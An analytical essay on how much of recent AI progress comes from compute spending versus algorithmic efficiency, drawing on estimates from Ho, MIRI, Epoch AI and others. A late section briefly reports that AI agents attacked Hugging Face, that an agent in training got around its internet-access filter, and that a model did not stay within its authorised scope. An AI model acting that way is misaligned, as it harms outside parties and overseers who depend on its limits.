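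Researchers can estimate how fast efficiency improves by picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fitting a line through them. Few models have reliable compute figures, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold a year, or about 240 million times. Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to the compute, capability and release date of many models. Ho fitted such a model on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that without this assumption, the estimated pace of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

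The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI fitted a line at each of many capability levels and averaged the slopes using subjective weights, which gave a 60-fold improvement a year. The median slope gives 16-fold. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter prefers the median because outliers affect it less.

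Several other estimates are around three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists Ho's original estimate alongside Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold and the threefold rate in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates don't measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* based its rate on the falling cost of running open models on benchmarks, which depends on the cost of generating answers rather than the cost of training the model.

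The table combines each estimate with 3.9-fold growth in physical compute. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho, 2024) | 12 times | 45% |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 23 times | 35% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 39 times | 30% |
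| 16 times (MIRI, median) | 62 times | 27% |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted mean) | 234 times | 20% |

The estimates in the MIRI rows are probably too high for developers at the frontier. They measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls, which happens partly because developers can train on that model's output. As Ho notes, such copying saves compute but doesn't let a developer reach a new level of capability with the compute it has. His own guess is also very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

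### Checking the total against a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI puts the rise in the highest score at about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate how the score depends on training compute. It rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. If better methods raise the score in the same way as more compute, the trend implies:

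growth in effective compute = e^(14 ÷ 6.5) to e^(15 ÷ 6.5) ≈ 9 to 10 times a year

With physical compute growing 3.9-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve only 2.2- to 2.6-fold. But training runs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's total compute. If they had not grown at all, efficiency would have to improve 9- to 10-fold a year, close to Ho's guess. The index therefore constrains the total growth in effective compute much better than it constrains the shares that came from physical compute and from efficiency. The slope may also be too steep. If larger models in the data also had better methods, the slope includes some of the effect of those methods, and effective compute has grown faster than this calculation suggests.

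The timing of the gains says more about pre-training. OpenAI's base-model loss, nearly flat through 2025, then fell about seven times as fast, but its best index score followed a much smoother path:

| Period | OpenAI's best score | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | 147 to 155 | about 12 points |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | 155 to 166 | about 15 points |

These short periods give only rough rates, but the pace clearly didn't rise sevenfold as the rate of improvement in loss did, so pre-training a better base model can't have set OpenAI's pace in 2025. The size of the final training run didn't set it either, because that very likely shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose that year, so the index is consistent with the broader claim that total research compute matters.

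Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The capabilities index showed no such slowdown up to September.

Comparisons between companies give mixed support to the idea that more compute produces better models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which would give it a lead of about 2.5 points if multiplying compute by e adds 6.5 points. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI. But Google DeepMind had almost as much compute as OpenAI, and in May 2026 Epoch AI considered it behind both companies at autonomous programming tasks. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but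 was still trying to catch up.

A single score also doesn't show what each developer chose to improve. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but scores 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Developers can train for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, so part of the rise in the index may not carry over to other work.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The decomposition counts algorithmic efficiency separately from spending, but spending may have produced some of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training old and new kinds of language model side by side. The oldest was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary as it goes. Since 2017, developers have replaced LSTMs with transformers, which are built around attention.

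The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The team extrapolated the curves to the budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's split between model size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
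| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both gains depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might give a gain of only about 20-fold. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with Ho's estimate of 2.8-fold a year (22,000-fold in all) for the same period.

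Scale dependence can make efficiency appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a method's advantage over an older one is proportional to compute raised to the power k. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, so:

yearly growth in measured efficiency = 4.1^k

In the reconstruction, the advantage of modern mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, which implies that k is about 0.35. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a twofold advantage that does not grow. The apparent pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline.

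This is a good reason to doubt that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing, but the numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching 2023 budgets meant extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Still, the two large changes accounted for most of the gain even when the team varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or better data.

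Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

Ho also points out that models improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain. He thinks better data is a more likely cause, and cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as careful filtering and synthetic text aimed at the skills developers want.

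Producing better data also takes compute. Estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out the compute used by any larger model that wrote its training text, so part of the effect of that compute looks like a gain in efficiency.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers need experiments to find even the methods that work at every scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Magic also found that many changes that improved tiny models did not improve big ones. If most ideas need expensive tests, hiring more researchers without buying more compute would achieve little.

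Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted this equation:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The elasticity σ is the percentage by which a company increases compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for less compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work.

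The equation gave a σ of 2.58, so if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of a frontier model, and σ came out at −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

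The results differ because the price of a FLOP and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Each FLOP became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more compute that wages fell as a share of spending, as expected when companies can substitute compute for labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests they couldn't replace them with labor.

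Counting experiments seems closer to how research works, since a useful idea has to work at full scale, but it relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments a company can run constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's figures for 2024, which imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. Neither value of σ is reliable enough to show how far researchers can replace compute.

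### How cheaply others catch up

Matching an existing model takes much less compute than building the original. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek came close to o1 within months while using less compute, perhaps with the help of distillation.

Epoch AI found that the best open model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. How much less compute a developer needs after such a delay depends on how fast the compute required to catch up falls. At MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year, a developer six and a half months behind needs 4.5 times less compute than the leader did. At 60-fold it needs about nine times less, and at threefold only 1.8 times less.

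Followers therefore show that a developer can match the leader's results without matching its spending. Their success is weaker evidence against the claim that compute sets the pace at the frontier, because someone has to produce the model they learn from and find out which ideas work.

Magic's claim to have matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute is a better test, since Magic credits tens of its own changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data rather than copying. Magic measured the combined effect of these changes directly instead of multiplying their separate effects, which can overstate the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate effects suggested a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold gain.

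Closed laboratories may already have similar methods. Magic's advantage over Kimi K2 on private code was 31-fold, while that of Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3-fold. If those figures are comparable, Magic needs about a ninth as much compute as Meta. Magic also prioritizes code and AI research over subjects such as local news, which a general-purpose developer can't neglect. Its figure of about $500,000 excludes the experiments behind the recipe. If outsiders confirm the result, it will show that a small company can replace a great deal of training compute with better methods, but it won't show how much research compute was needed to find those methods.

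### AI systems as researchers

AI could weaken the link between spending and progress by doing some of the research itself. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a slower change in finished work. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

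How much this speeds up research is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite two surveys. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR published its own assessment of research at Anthropic in November. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

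Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help before progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff:

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year, the return is 1. Each extra index point would then have to make research about 15% more productive. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was about 9% per point. If they became twice as productive, it was about 4%.

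The conclusion that AI research is not yet self-sustaining depends on how fast efficiency is improving, which is uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Anthropic's figure would then exceed that threshold, although Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

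People may remain a bottleneck even if compute is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI can do only a share α of the tasks. With unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed:

human capacity ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily progress on one task can substitute for progress on another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and AI that can do 90% of them raises it at most 100-fold.

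AI systems that do research run on the same chips as other AI work. Replacing human researchers with them eases a staff shortage but increases demand for compute, so spending on chips becomes more important unless the methods they find save more compute than the research uses.

### Limits that money doesn't remove

In 2026, safety problems held up some training runs that OpenAI could afford. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Its September post *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

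OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

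At 15 points a year, two weeks without any progress would reduce the index's gain by only about 0.6 points, and a developer can use the idle chips for other work in the meantime. A six-month pause would reduce the gain by up to 7.5 points, and spending more on chips would not shorten it. If developers adopted the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, those limits would set the pace of improvement, however much compute developers could afford.

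Local opposition also limits data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of annual spending on AI chips and data centres at the 2026 rate.

### If spending stopped growing

The claim that compute and data set the pace is easiest to defend when it covers everything a frontier developer spends on research, including experiments, synthetic data and post-training. Efficiency estimates count gains from better data as gains from better methods, so including data makes the claim stronger. Even then, it is about how fast the frontier moves, not which company leads.

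The main uncertainty is how much of the efficiency gain would continue if budgets stopped growing. Suppose OpenAI's annual compute spending stayed flat while chips kept improving by 30% a year. The table starts from Ho's threefold growth in efficiency and uses 6.5 index points for each factor of e.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps tripling | 11.7 times | 16 |
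| Spending is flat, and efficiency doesn't depend on compute | 3.9 times | 9 |
| Spending is flat, and efficiency depends partly on compute (k = 0.35) | 2.7 times | 6 |
| Spending is flat, and efficiency depends entirely on compute | 1.6 times | 3 |

Growth in spending would then account for between 45% and 80% of the pace of improvement. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and doesn't depend on compute at all, the share falls to 30%. The third row is only illustrative, because it applies an exponent from a comparison between transformers and LSTMs to all of today's methods.

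The table also leaves out delays. Researchers could still apply ideas from earlier, better-funded years, so progress might not slow at once. Whitfill and Wu's disagreement would matter more over time. If researchers can substitute for compute, a developer could keep up the pace by hiring more of them or using AI. But if every good idea needs a frontier-size experiment, a fixed budget would also limit how many ideas the developer could test.
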